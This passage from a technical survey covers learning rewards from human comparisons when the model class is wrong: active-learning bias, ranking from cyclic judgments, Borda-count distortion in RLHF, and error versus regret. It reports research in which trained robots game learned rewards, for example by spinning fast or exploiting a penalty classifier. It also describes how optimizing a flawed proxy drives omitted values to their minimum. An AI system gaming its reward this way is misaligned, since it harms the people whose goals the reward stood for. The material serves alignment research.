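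Self-confirming limits can also arise without misfit. Suppose the seasoning class also contained the correct reward, with an ideal of 0.6. This reward predicts the same answers as "hotter is better" on pairs between 0 and 0.5, so a learner that asked only about those pairs would never learn which of the two is right. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) proves the stronger result that a wrong equilibrium can persist even when a Bayesian's actions keep changing slightly and could in principle reveal the truth, provided that the initial belief is concentrated near that equilibrium.

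### A patient seller who never settles

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) fully characterizes when beliefs converge in a model with two candidates. An agent repeatedly chooses one of a finite set of actions and receives a payoff equal to a fixed average for that action plus random noise. Each candidate specifies an average payoff for every action, and both may be wrong. The agent knows how noisy the payoffs are, updates by Bayes' rule and wants to maximize total payoff, discounting later payoffs at a rate r that is higher for more impatient agents.

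For action a, let π(a) be the true average payoff, π₁(a) and π₀(a) the two candidates' predictions, and σ the size of the noise. The log odds in favour of candidate 1 then drift at the rate

[(π₀(a) − π(a))² − (π₁(a) − π(a))²] / (2σ²)

On average, the belief moves towards the candidate whose prediction is closer to the truth for the action the agent is taking. The comparison again uses the difference in Kullback–Leibler divergence, now calculated for one action at a time.

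The belief can converge to only two kinds of limit. The first is certainty in one candidate, which can be a limit only if the action that candidate recommends produces payoffs closer to its own prediction than to its rival's, or if both candidates predict the same payoff for that action. The second is a belief at which the best action is uninformative because both candidates predict the same payoff for it, so nothing the agent sees can change the odds. Beliefs converge with probability 1 if either kind of limit exists and with probability 0 if neither does.

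Their main example is a seller with three possible prices, rescaled to −1, 0 and 1. One candidate holds that the high price is best, and the other that the low price is best:

| Price | Profit if "high is best" | Profit if "low is best" | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes "high is best" charges 1 and earns −1.3 on average. This is closer to the −3 predicted by "low is best" than to the 1 the seller expected, so the belief drifts towards "low is best". At the low price, it drifts back towards "high is best". As under the serving rule, acting on either belief produces evidence against it.

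When a middle price is available, the outcome depends on the seller's patience. A myopic seller, who cares only about current profit, charges the middle price, 0, whenever the probability of "high is best" is between 1/4 and 3/4. Both candidates predict the same profit at that price, so the belief stops moving and the seller keeps charging it forever. For a patient seller with an even belief, testing the high or the low price has an expected current profit of −1, but the seller expects to earn 1 forever after finding out which candidate is right. If r is below 6/σ², the seller never charges the middle price, and the belief and price never stop moving.

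The patient seller does worse than the impatient one. The middle price is the best of the three, with a loss of 0.3 compared with 1.3 for the others, and only the impatient seller settles on it. In a realizable problem, enough patience would lead to the best action. Here the patient seller keeps accepting larger losses to gain information, because the value of certainty never seems to fall, even though the seller never becomes certain. An active preference learner resembles the patient seller, since it chooses questions for the information they provide and avoids those on which all the candidates agree.

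The learner is guaranteed to converge at every level of patience if the same candidate is at least as close to the truth as its rival for every action. The seasoning example does not meet this condition, because each reward is right on some pairs where the other is wrong. If the 32% of "milder" answers were random slips, spread evenly over all pairs, "hotter is better" would be closer to the truth everywhere. Neither the removal rule nor the serving rule could then permanently prevent the learner from converging to it.

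For more general classes, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) showed in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* that only "uniform" Berk–Nash equilibria can be long-run outcomes. In these equilibria, the action is a best response to every candidate that fits best. The equilibrium an agent reaches can depend on its initial beliefs.

### How large the bias is in practice

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, measured the effect in simulations. Bayesian adaptive design picks the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the parameters, as Merker and colleagues' learner does. They define active learning bias as

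bias = (expected loss of the adaptively trained model / expected loss of the best model in the class) − 1

The loss is the negative log-likelihood of answers from the reference distribution. A bias of 0.1 means the learner's loss is 10% higher than the lowest loss possible in its model class. Misfit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the best model, averaged over the reference distribution.

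The first experiments used regression, with 100 questions in each of 1,000 simulated runs. The true curve was quadratic. When the model class was quadratic or cubic, adaptive questions reduced the loss faster than random ones, and both approached the lowest possible loss. When the class contained only straight lines, adaptive questions led to a higher loss than random ones, and the bias was larger in runs with more misfit.

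An unrepresentative set of questions was enough to cause the bias here, even though earlier answers did not influence later questions. In this kind of regression, the most informative questions do not depend on the answers, so the learner could have chosen them all in advance.

They then simulated a preference-learning task in which a person repeatedly accepts or rejects a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10. The reference distribution was uniform over 200 random gambles. The learner's class came from expected utility theory and had one unknown parameter, α, which controls how fast the value of money grows with the amount. It valued a gamble with chance p of winning G and chance 1 − p of losing L at

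p × G^α − (1 − p) × L^α

When the simulated people followed this formula, adaptive questions found the best α faster than random ones. In other runs, the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and give losses up to twice the weight of equal gains. No value of α could fit their choices, and in those runs adaptive questions gave systematically higher loss than random ones. Bias generally increased with misfit, though the relationship was weaker than in the regressions.

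These simulations used 100 questions, so they show the learner's trend but do not prove a limit. Sloman and colleagues also note that active learning bias does not always appear in practice. Still, the class and the people came from two well-known theories of choice, and a designer could easily overlook the misfit between them.

Assuming more noise reduced the bias. In the regressions, raising the assumed noise level from its true value of 100 to 1,000 reduced the largest misfit, by the paper's measure, from 4.44 to 1.85. Adaptive questions then ended with almost the same loss as random ones. The improvement was nearly identical when the learner kept the questions it would have chosen under the lower noise setting, so it came almost entirely from wider predictions rather than better questions. Assuming noisier choices also helped in the gambling task, and in a separate classification test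 it reduced the bias without removing it.

Part of this protection comes from the way the loss is measured. With 10% assumed slips, the seasoning learner that ended on "milder is better" has an average loss of 1.60 on the reference distribution, compared with 0.81 for the best reward, a bias of 98%. With 40% assumed slips, the two losses are 0.79 and 0.64, a bias of 23%. The loss and bias are lower because the model is less confident, but the learner has still picked a reward that is wrong on 68% of pairs. Assuming more noise also makes each answer count for less, a drawback that Sloman and colleagues acknowledge. At 40%, each answer multiplies the odds by 1.5, compared with nine at 10%, and twenty random questions lead to odds of about 19 to one instead of 7 million to one.

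### Reweighting the answers

In 2005, Masashi Sugiyama proposed fitting a misspecified model with importance weights. Each answer's weight is its question's frequency in the reference distribution divided by that question's frequency in the query distribution. The best-fitting candidate is then the one closest to the truth on the reference distribution.

Weights still cannot replace answers to questions that the learner never asks. If it asks only about dishes with heats between 0.4 and 1, it misses the 64% of reference pairs that contain a milder dish. The simplest repair is to mix in random questions. If 10% of questions are drawn from the whole scale, the weighted answers recover the true split of 68 to 32 on average, although each answer about a pair with a milder dish carries a weight of 10. Without weights, random questions would have to make up more than 61% of the total for "hotter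 is better" to win.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, show how misfit and unrepresentative questions combine. Their bound on the learner's squared error multiplies the square of the worst misfit by the largest ratio of the reference distribution to the query distribution. That ratio is 10 in the example with 10% random questions, and infinite if the learner never asks about some part of the reference distribution.

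They also split the error into three parts: the error of the best model in the class, the distance between that model and the learned one, and a term that depends on whether these two differences point the same way. Suppose the true value of an option is 10 and the best model predicts 8. A learned model that predicts 7 has a squared error of 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. One that predicts 9 is just as far from the best model, but its squared error is 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, because its estimation error partly offsets the best model's error.

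R-IDeA selects questions that are informative and representative and that also push the estimate in this helpful direction. In the paper's experiments, it did better than methods that aimed only at informative questions, only at representative ones, or at both. However, the offset from the third term can at most cancel the second term, because no model in the class has a lower error, averaged over the reference distribution, than the best one.

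### Updating more cautiously

Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate assigned to the answer. Generalised Bayesian updating instead multiplies the candidate's probability by e^(−ωℓ), where ℓ is any loss that measures how badly the candidate did and the learning rate ω controls how strongly the data count. The two rules are the same when ω = 1 and ℓ is the negative log-likelihood.

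Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use the rule both to learn from answers and to choose questions. They argue that R-IDeA makes only the choice of questions robust, because it still learns from the answers in the ordinary way. In one example, a learner tries to locate two objects by measuring the strength of their signals at points it chooses. When some measurements are corrupted, ordinary Bayesian design explores poorly and finds neither object, while the generalised version finds both. Overall, their method performs about as well as the ordinary one when the model is correct and tends to do better when the model is wrong.

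They cover misfit from outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. This would help with the coriander dish, where a single unusual answer should not outweigh many others. Choosing ω is harder, because most methods need data and the learner starts with none. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls existing designs based on generalised posteriors "ad hoc" and proposes deriving robustness from a max–min problem instead, in which the learner picks the question with the best worst-case result.

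When stable judgments contradict the class, as in the seasoning example, lowering ω has the same effect as assuming more noise. With ω = 0.1, twenty random questions lead to odds of about five to one instead of 7 million to one. If the questions are limited to heats from 0.4 to 1, the odds still move towards "milder is better", but more slowly. The removal rule still has two self-confirming limits, and the serving rule still has none. Replacing the log-likelihood with another loss changes which candidate counts as closest, but the learner still averages that loss over the questions it asked. Open-minded Bayesianism instead changes the class by leaving room for candidates not yet on the list.

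## When the judgments themselves cannot be ranked

When a person's judgments form a cycle, no reward can match them all, however large the class of candidate rewards. At best, a learner can find a reward whose ranking of the options contradicts as few judgments as possible.

### A cycle of three dishes

Suppose a person choosing between two dishes takes the fresher one if it is at least two days fresher, and otherwise takes the hotter one. Dish A is hot and two days old, B is medium and one day old, and C is mild and made today. The person takes A over B and B over C, because in each pair the ages differ by only a day and the older dish is hotter. But they take C over A, because C is two days fresher. They follow the rule without error, so asking again gives the same cycle.

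Three dishes have six possible rankings. The rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B each contradict one of the three answers, and the other three contradict two. The first three therefore tie for best, and the best-in-class error ν is 1/3.

CAL, the learner that eliminates every reward an answer contradicts, asks two questions here and infers the answer to the third:

| Questions asked, in either order | Ranking that survives | Answer it gets wrong |
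|---|---|---|
| A or B, B or C | A–B–C | C over A |
| B or C, A or C | B–C–A | A over B |
| A or C, A or B | C–A–B | B over C |

The survivor is always one of the best rankings, but the order of the questions decides which dish comes top.

On a longer menu, a cycle can make CAL's final ranking contradict more answers. Suppose there are 20 dishes, and the person always prefers the one with the lower number, except that they take dish 20 over dish 1. The ranking from 1 to 20 contradicts only one of the 190 answers. If CAL asks about dishes 1 and 20 first, it eliminates every ranking that puts 1 above 20. But the person prefers dish 1 to each of the 18 dishes in between, and each of those to dish 20, so a ranking with 20 above 1 must contradict at least one of those two answers for each dish in between. CAL then ends with at least 18 contradictions.

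### Finding a ranking with few contradictions

*An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences* (Ailon, 2012) gives a method with a guarantee for this problem. The class contains every ranking of n options, and a ranking's loss is the number of pairs it orders differently from the person. The method assumes that each pair has one fixed answer, but nothing about why the answers conflict.

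Minimizing this loss is hard even for someone who has all the answers. Draw an arrow from the preferred option to the other one in every pair, then line the options up from best to worst. Each contradicted answer is an arrow that points backwards. Finding the line-up with the fewest backward arrows is the minimum feedback arc set problem for tournaments, which is NP-hard. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy found an algorithm that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum in polynomial time, but it may need all n(n − 1)/2 answers. Ailon adapts it to need far fewer:

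1. Sort the options with QuickSort. Pick an option at random, ask the person to compare it with all the others, put those they prefer in front of it and the rest behind, and repeat within each part.
2. Ask about a random sample of pairs to estimate the loss of the current ranking. If it contradicts more than about a share ε² of the pairs, stop and keep these options together as a block. Do the same if only a handful of options are left.
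3. Otherwise, look for single options that would cause clearly fewer contradictions in another position, judging by sampled answers, and move them.
4. Cut the ranking in two at a random point in its middle third, and return to step 2 with each part.

QuickSort takes about n log n questions, and its expected loss is at most three times the minimum. In the example with 20 dishes, it produces 18 contradictions if its first pick is dish 1 or dish 20, and one otherwise. The average is 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7.

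The later steps produce an ordered list of blocks. Some ranking that keeps the blocks in this order has a loss within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, so the learner can infer the answers for pairs in different blocks. Within the large blocks, every ranking contradicts many answers, so a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate the loss. If ε is 0.1, for example, every ranking contradicts at least 1% of the pairs in these blocks taken together. An estimate accurate to within 0.1% of the pairs is then accurate to within a tenth of the lowest possible loss. In the smallest blocks, the learner asks about every pair.

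Finding the blocks takes at most on the order of n log⁵ n / ε⁶ questions on average, and the method succeeds with constant probability. This bound covers only the number of questions, and finding the best ranking within a large block can still be computationally hard. Ailon suggests standard approximations for that step.

### Why the guarantee is relative

Most of the agnostic learners described earlier guarantee an error of at most ν + ε. Ailon's guarantee is about (1 + ε)ν, which is much stronger when the person's judgments are nearly consistent.

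Suppose there are 1,000 dishes, and the best ranking contradicts 10 of the person's 499,500 answers. An additive guarantee of 0.1% allows about 500 more contradictions, enough to move the top dish to the middle of the ranking. A relative guarantee with ε = 0.1 allows one more contradiction. Two rankings can differ only on pairs where one of them contradicts the person, so under the relative guarantee the learned ranking differs from the best one on at most 11 + 10 = 21 pairs.

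A learner could aim for an additive error of one pair in 499,500, but random sampling would then need more questions than there are pairs. More generally, Ailon notes that keeping each option within a constant number of places of its correct position requires an additive precision of order 1/n. Under the standard sampling bound, that precision requires at least on the order of n² answers.

### Comparing every ranking with a pivot

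Ailon's division into blocks can fail if the class contains only some rankings, such as those that linear rewards produce, because the class may not include a ranking that keeps the blocks in order. In *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (2011), Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra avoid this problem by working with whole rankings.

The learner starts from any ranking, called the pivot. For each option, it samples about the same number of opponents at every scale of distance in the pivot, so it asks about a large share of the nearby options and a small share of the distant ones. It weights the answers to correct for this uneven sampling and uses them to estimate how many more or fewer contradictions any other ranking would have than the pivot. The error of this estimate is at most ε times the number of pairs on which the two rankings differ. The learner then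 takes the ranking with the lowest estimate as its new pivot and repeats. Each round shrinks the excess over roughly (1 + ε)ν by a constant factor.

A few questions about distant pairs are enough because a ranking can't reverse such a pair without reversing many others. If two options are 500 places apart in the pivot, one of them has to move at least 250 places to reverse them, and that alone reverses at least 250 pairs.

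The method needs on the order of n log⁴ n / ε³ questions, regardless of ν. For linear rewards with d features, Ailon and colleagues prove a bound of about dn log³ n / ε², which is smaller when there are few features.

Bounds based on the disagreement coefficient θ are of little use for the class of all rankings. Moving one option past another changes at most n − 1 pairs, a share of at most 2/n. But such a move can reverse any pair we choose, so the rankings within 2/n of the best one disagree, between them, about every pair, and θ is at least n/2. The VC dimension d is n − 1, so θ × d is about as large as the number of pairs. Ignoring distances below ν reduces the bound to about n/ν, but this still approaches n² as ν falls towards 1/n, so the bound allows for more questions when the person is more consistent.

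With ε = 0.5 and constants left out, Ailon's formula drops below the total number of pairs only at about 400 million options, and the formula from Ailon and colleagues only at about half a million. For a menu of 1,000 dishes, neither formula guarantees fewer judgments than comparing every pair.

### Pooled answers and the Borda count

A group can produce a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. If three people rank the dishes A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Developers of language models often fit a single Bradley–Terry reward to comparisons pooled from many raters.

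In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but is not available to the learner, such as who is answering or which instructions they received. They prove that the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count, which is the average share of answers an option wins against the options on the list. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of questions about every pair and a separate reward for each option. In the group's cycle, each dish wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same reward.

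The Borda count can also rank the wrong option first when there is no cycle. In one of their examples, option A is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, while B wins 90% of its comparisons with C. B therefore wins 65% of its comparisons overall, compared with 60% for A, so the fitted model ranks B first, even though A is worth 6 on average and B only 2.8. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda's rule, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head to head.

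Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on a dataset in which some labels favour the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the less harmful one. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that the prompt would not reveal which criterion applied. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of pairs, one trained only on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and one trained on both in 25.1%.

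### How the choice of questions changes the count

The theorem assumes that the learner asks about all pairs equally often, which an active learner does not do. The proof starts from a condition that also holds for other query distributions. Let w(x, y) be the share of questions that compare x with y, p(x, y) the share of those answers that favour x, and σ the logistic function. When the logistic loss is at its minimum, every option x satisfies

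Σ w(x, y) × σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ w(x, y) × p(x, y)

where the sums run over all the opponents y. In other words, the model predicts exactly as many wins for each option as it actually had.

Suppose first that the learner draws the two options independently, picking option y with probability μ(y). Then w(x, y) is proportional to μ(x)μ(y), and μ(x) cancels:

Σ μ(y) × σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ μ(y) × p(x, y)

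We can let y range over every option, including x itself, because this adds the same term, μ(x)/2, to both sides. The right side is now a Borda count that weights each opponent by how often the learner draws it. The left side is the same increasing function of r(x) for every option, so the fitted rewards rank the options by this weighted count.

In the example with A, B and C, A's weighted count minus B's is 0.1 − 0.4μ(C). B comes first if C makes up more than a quarter of the draws, and A comes first if C makes up less.

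Active learners usually choose pairs in which one option depends on the other, so each option has its own mix of opponents and μ(x) no longer cancels. An option that mostly faces strong rivals can lose most of its comparisons and still have a high fitted reward, so no single weighted count gives the ranking in general. We can still solve the original condition for three options. If the learner asks about A–C and B–C equally often, A ranks first only if the learner asks about A–B more than 1.5 times as often as about each of the other pairs. When all three pairs are asked about equally often, A and B have the closest fitted rewards, so a learner that concentrates on close pairs could cross this threshold and reverse the ranking.

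### How far the result can fall below the best average

Comparisons do not always reveal which option is better on average. Suppose half the population gains 3 from having B instead of A and the other half loses 1, so B is better on average. In another population, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so A is better. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that both populations would split evenly between A and B, so no learner could use the comparisons to tell them apart.

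Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility this can lose. They assume that each user values every option between 0 and 1 and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a number β. At β = 4.6, a user picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of what the method chooses, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited answers.

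If each user answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is 2.34 at β = 4.6. The proof uses a small minority with strong tastes. Suppose 2.3% of users value dish A at 1 and all other dishes at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and all other dishes at 0.01. Every comparison then splits about evenly, so the answers do not single out A, although its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other dish.

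Gölz and colleagues prove that the Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this expression, or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the lowest possible. Maximal lotteries, another voting rule, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat its choice more than half the time on average. In the three-dish cycle, it chooses each dish a third of the time.

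The gap widens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a Bradley–Terry reward and then trains a language model to score highly on it while staying close to a starting model. Distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The proof uses three options, A, B and C, and nearly all the comparisons include C. A tiny minority values only B. Everyone else values C most, A slightly and B not at all. Because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so the fitted reward ranks B above A even though A has a far higher average utility. This error matters because the starting model almost never produces C, the option with the highest reward. The trained model has to stay close to the starting model, so it mostly produces B, which has a higher reward than A. Nash learning from human feedback, a version of maximal lotteries that also stays close to the starting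 model, has the lowest possible distortion.

If the selection of one option for a pair can depend on the other option, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit at any β. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between language models. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their proof relies on specially constructed populations, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether adaptive sampling distorts real leaderboards.

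## Is the best-fitting reward good enough to act on?

An agnostic learner's guarantee limits its error rate but not its regret. A cook or a robot using the best-fitting reward looks for the option with the highest score. That option is often extreme, and the reward can be badly wrong about it.

### Low error and high regret

In the seasoning example, "hotter is better" agrees with 68% of the person's judgments but leads a cook to serve a dish of heat 1, for a regret of 0.4. Every dish with a heat between 0.2 and 1 is closer to the ideal of 0.6, so the person would prefer a randomly chosen dish 80% of the time. A random dish is (0.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.26 away from the ideal on average, so choosing dishes at random would work better than maximizing this reward.

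The misfit in this example is large, but the same thing can happen when it is small. Suppose a menu has 31 dishes with heats of 0.30, 0.31 and so on up to 0.60, plus one dish of heat 1. "Hotter is better" is right about every pair of milder dishes and wrong only about the 31 pairs, out of 496, that include the hottest dish. Its error rate is 6.25%, compared with 93.75% for "milder is better". But a cook who follows "hotter is better" picks the worst dish on the menu, with a regret of 0.4, while a cook who follows "milder is better" picks the dish of heat 0.30, with a regret of 0.3. With enough answers, an agnostic learner would choose "hotter is better", despite its higher regret.

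The more options there are, the lower the error rate must be to rule out the worst choice. Suppose the person can rank n options and the reference distribution gives every pair the same probability. If the person prefers k options to the one that the learned reward scores highest, the reward contradicts at least k of the n(n − 1)/2 pairwise judgments. An error rate of ν therefore guarantees only that at most νn(n − 1)/2 options are better than the chosen one. To guarantee that the chosen option isn't the worst, ν must be below 2/n, which is 6.25% for 32 options and 0.0002% for a million. A low enough error rate limits regret on any fixed set of options, but no single nonzero rate is low enough for every set, and a language model chooses among far more than a million possible replies.

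An uneven reference distribution adds to the problem. If an option appears in only 0.1% of comparisons, misjudging it completely adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Yet choosing the option with the highest score favours options that the reward overrates. If the reward's mistakes fell on random options instead, its top choice would usually still be good.

### Rewards that leave out something the person values

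*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that maximizes a reward based on only some of the attributes a person cares about. The person wants more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The paper proves that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards the reward.

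This does no great harm if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off:

- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if every attribute has diminishing returns, so that the utility gained per unit of resources tends to zero as the attribute grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and that the resources needed per unit increase in an attribute never fall below some positive amount.

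They illustrate this with a system that recommends content, where the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If the reward covers only two of these, the total value to the designer eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two the designer picks.

A reward that omits something people value can still fit the comparisons well. Suppose a person values the sum of two independent, normally distributed attributes, and the options in the comparisons vary ten times as much in the first as in the second. A reward that ignores the second attribute contradicts only about 3% of the person's judgments. The harm comes when an agent optimizing this reward pushes the second attribute far below any value in those comparisons.

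The theorem does not cover the seasoning example, where the reward has the wrong shape but omits nothing. In both cases, the reward is roughly right over the usual range, and the agent leaves that range.

### Accurate rewards that produced poor robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the gap between error and regret in simulated robots. A program answered comparisons using a known true reward, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of the answers. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

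| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new comparisons | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the robots did not fail because they were poorly trained. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was slightly correlated with success in the comparisons, but the robot spun at speeds far above those in the comparisons. In the feeding task, most spoons in the comparisons approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even to a point behind the patient's head.

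More data did not reliably help. In the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the robot's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

In these failures, the network received all the information it needed to work out the true reward, so misfit was not an obvious cause. Tien and colleagues created misfit in another version of the feeding task by hiding from the network what happened to the food. The success rate dropped from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information damaged the learned reward but not the robot's ability to do the task.

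Judgments can also mislead a learner when people value a state partly for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the best-fitting reward produces severely misaligned behaviour, even if the person conflates means with ends only slightly.

### Small errors in the model of the person

The learner's model of how rewards produce behaviour can be wrong even when the reward class is right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a small error in that model matters. Their learner watches a person act instead of asking for comparisons, and picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable.

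In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any ε > 0, there is a hypothetical person whose behaviour is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of ε from the model in every situation and under every reward. Yet the squared distance between the reward parameters learned from that person's actions and the true ones is more than half the largest squared distance possible.

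The construction uses continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. Under certain rewards, the person is far more likely than the model predicts to take exactly the actions in the data. These spikes in probability are so narrow that they barely change the person's overall behaviour but completely change which reward best explains the data. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such a person unlikely in practice, because the person's biases would have to match the observed actions.

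Their positive result rules out these spikes by requiring strong log-concavity. This means that the log probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. For a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must never make them switch. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

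(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

so halving the divergence halves the bound. In simulations with short-sighted or overconfident people, the error stayed small when the divergence was small. The same was true when they built a simulated person from ten people's attempts to land a spacecraft in a video game.

*Human irrationality* (2021) is less reassuring about the usual default, which is to assume that the person is noisily rational. It compared learners that made this assumption with learners that knew which bias the person had. The wrong assumption did far more damage than any difference between the biases. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may walk towards a small reward because they cannot see a larger one further away, and the learner wrongly concludes that they prefer the small one. The two findings are compatible, because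 a bound that grows with the divergence guarantees little when the bias is large.

The linear bound assumes that the true reward is in the class, so it does not apply to the seasoning example. It also limits the error in the parameters, not the regret. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan explain that they cannot bound regret without knowing where the agent will act, because some environments amplify small differences between rewards.

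### Optimizing the reward less hard

One reply to these results is to use the learned reward without fully maximizing it. Suppose the cook in the seasoning example draws n random dishes and serves the hottest. A larger n means stronger optimization of "hotter is better". The average distance from the person's ideal is

n/(n + 1) − 0.6 + 2 × 0.6^(n+1)/(n + 1)

| Dishes drawn (n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
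|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.215 | 0.249 | 0.310 | 0.390 |

A little optimization helps, but from six dishes on the cook does worse than with a single random dish.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased.

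They also propose a rule for when to stop. An agent's behavior can be described by a vector that records how often it takes each action in each state, and a reward is a direction in the same space. A step increases the true reward if the angle between the step and the true reward is less than 90°. If the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the learned one, any step within 90° − θ of the learned reward is safe, and the agent stops when no such step is left. The guarantee does not assume realizability, but someone has to supply θ. If their estimate is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the agent stops early and gets less true reward than it could have.

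Quantilization needs even less from the learned reward. The agent takes a base distribution P that people consider reasonably safe, keeps the fraction q of it that the learned reward scores highest, and picks at random from that fraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might select the rotten one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition in which an option's probability is never more than its probability under P divided by q. If the base distribution leads to a disaster 0.1% of the time and q is 10%, the quantilizer does so at most 1% of the time.

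This bound holds for any learned reward, so it doesn't assume realizability, but it doesn't guarantee any improvement. In the seasoning example, choosing from the hottest half of the dishes gives an average regret of 0.17, compared with 0.26 for a random dish. A learner that had settled on "milder is better" would choose from the mildest half and have an average regret of 0.35.

RLHF limits optimization with its penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(ηR), where R is the reward and η sets how strongly it counts. Guarantees for this method usually assume realizability, which *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) calls a standard assumption. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, remove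 it. Over T rounds, their bound on total regret has the form

η × (a term for learning from limited data + Tζ²)

where ζ is the largest gap, over all situations and actions, between the true reward and the closest reward in the class. The first term grows slowly in many standard classes, but the second adds ηζ² in every round, however much data the learner has. In the seasoning example, if "hotter is better" gives a dish its heat as a score and the person's satisfaction is 1 minus the distance from 0.6, ζ is 0.4.

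The ζ in this bound is a worst-case gap, so it can be large even when the average error over the comparisons is low. The bound also measures regret against the best policy under the same penalty, so a smaller η reduces the regret partly by making that policy more conservative. Finally, Hong, Wang and colleagues give their learner numerical rewards and leave learning from comparisons for future work.

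A penalty can fail in practice too. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize behaviour unlike that in the comparisons, then subtracted from the learned reward a penalty based on the classifier's output. Performance got worse at every penalty strength they tried, apparently because the robot learned to exploit the classifier as well.

### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

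Another approach is to ask about the differences between rewards that affect behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* lets the designer choose a measure of agreement between two rewards, such as whether they rank trajectories in the same way. Ideally the learner would pick the question that most increases agreement with the true reward. The true reward is unknown, so the learner instead picks the question expected to most increase agreement between two candidates drawn from its posterior.

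The method worked well when the learner had to apply its reward in a new setting. In one test, the learner asked about one simulated robot arm that fed a patient, then used the reward on a different arm. It learned better rewards than a learner that only reduced uncertainty about the reward's parameters. However, the simulated people answered according to rewards among the learner's candidates, so the test did not cover the case where no candidate matches.

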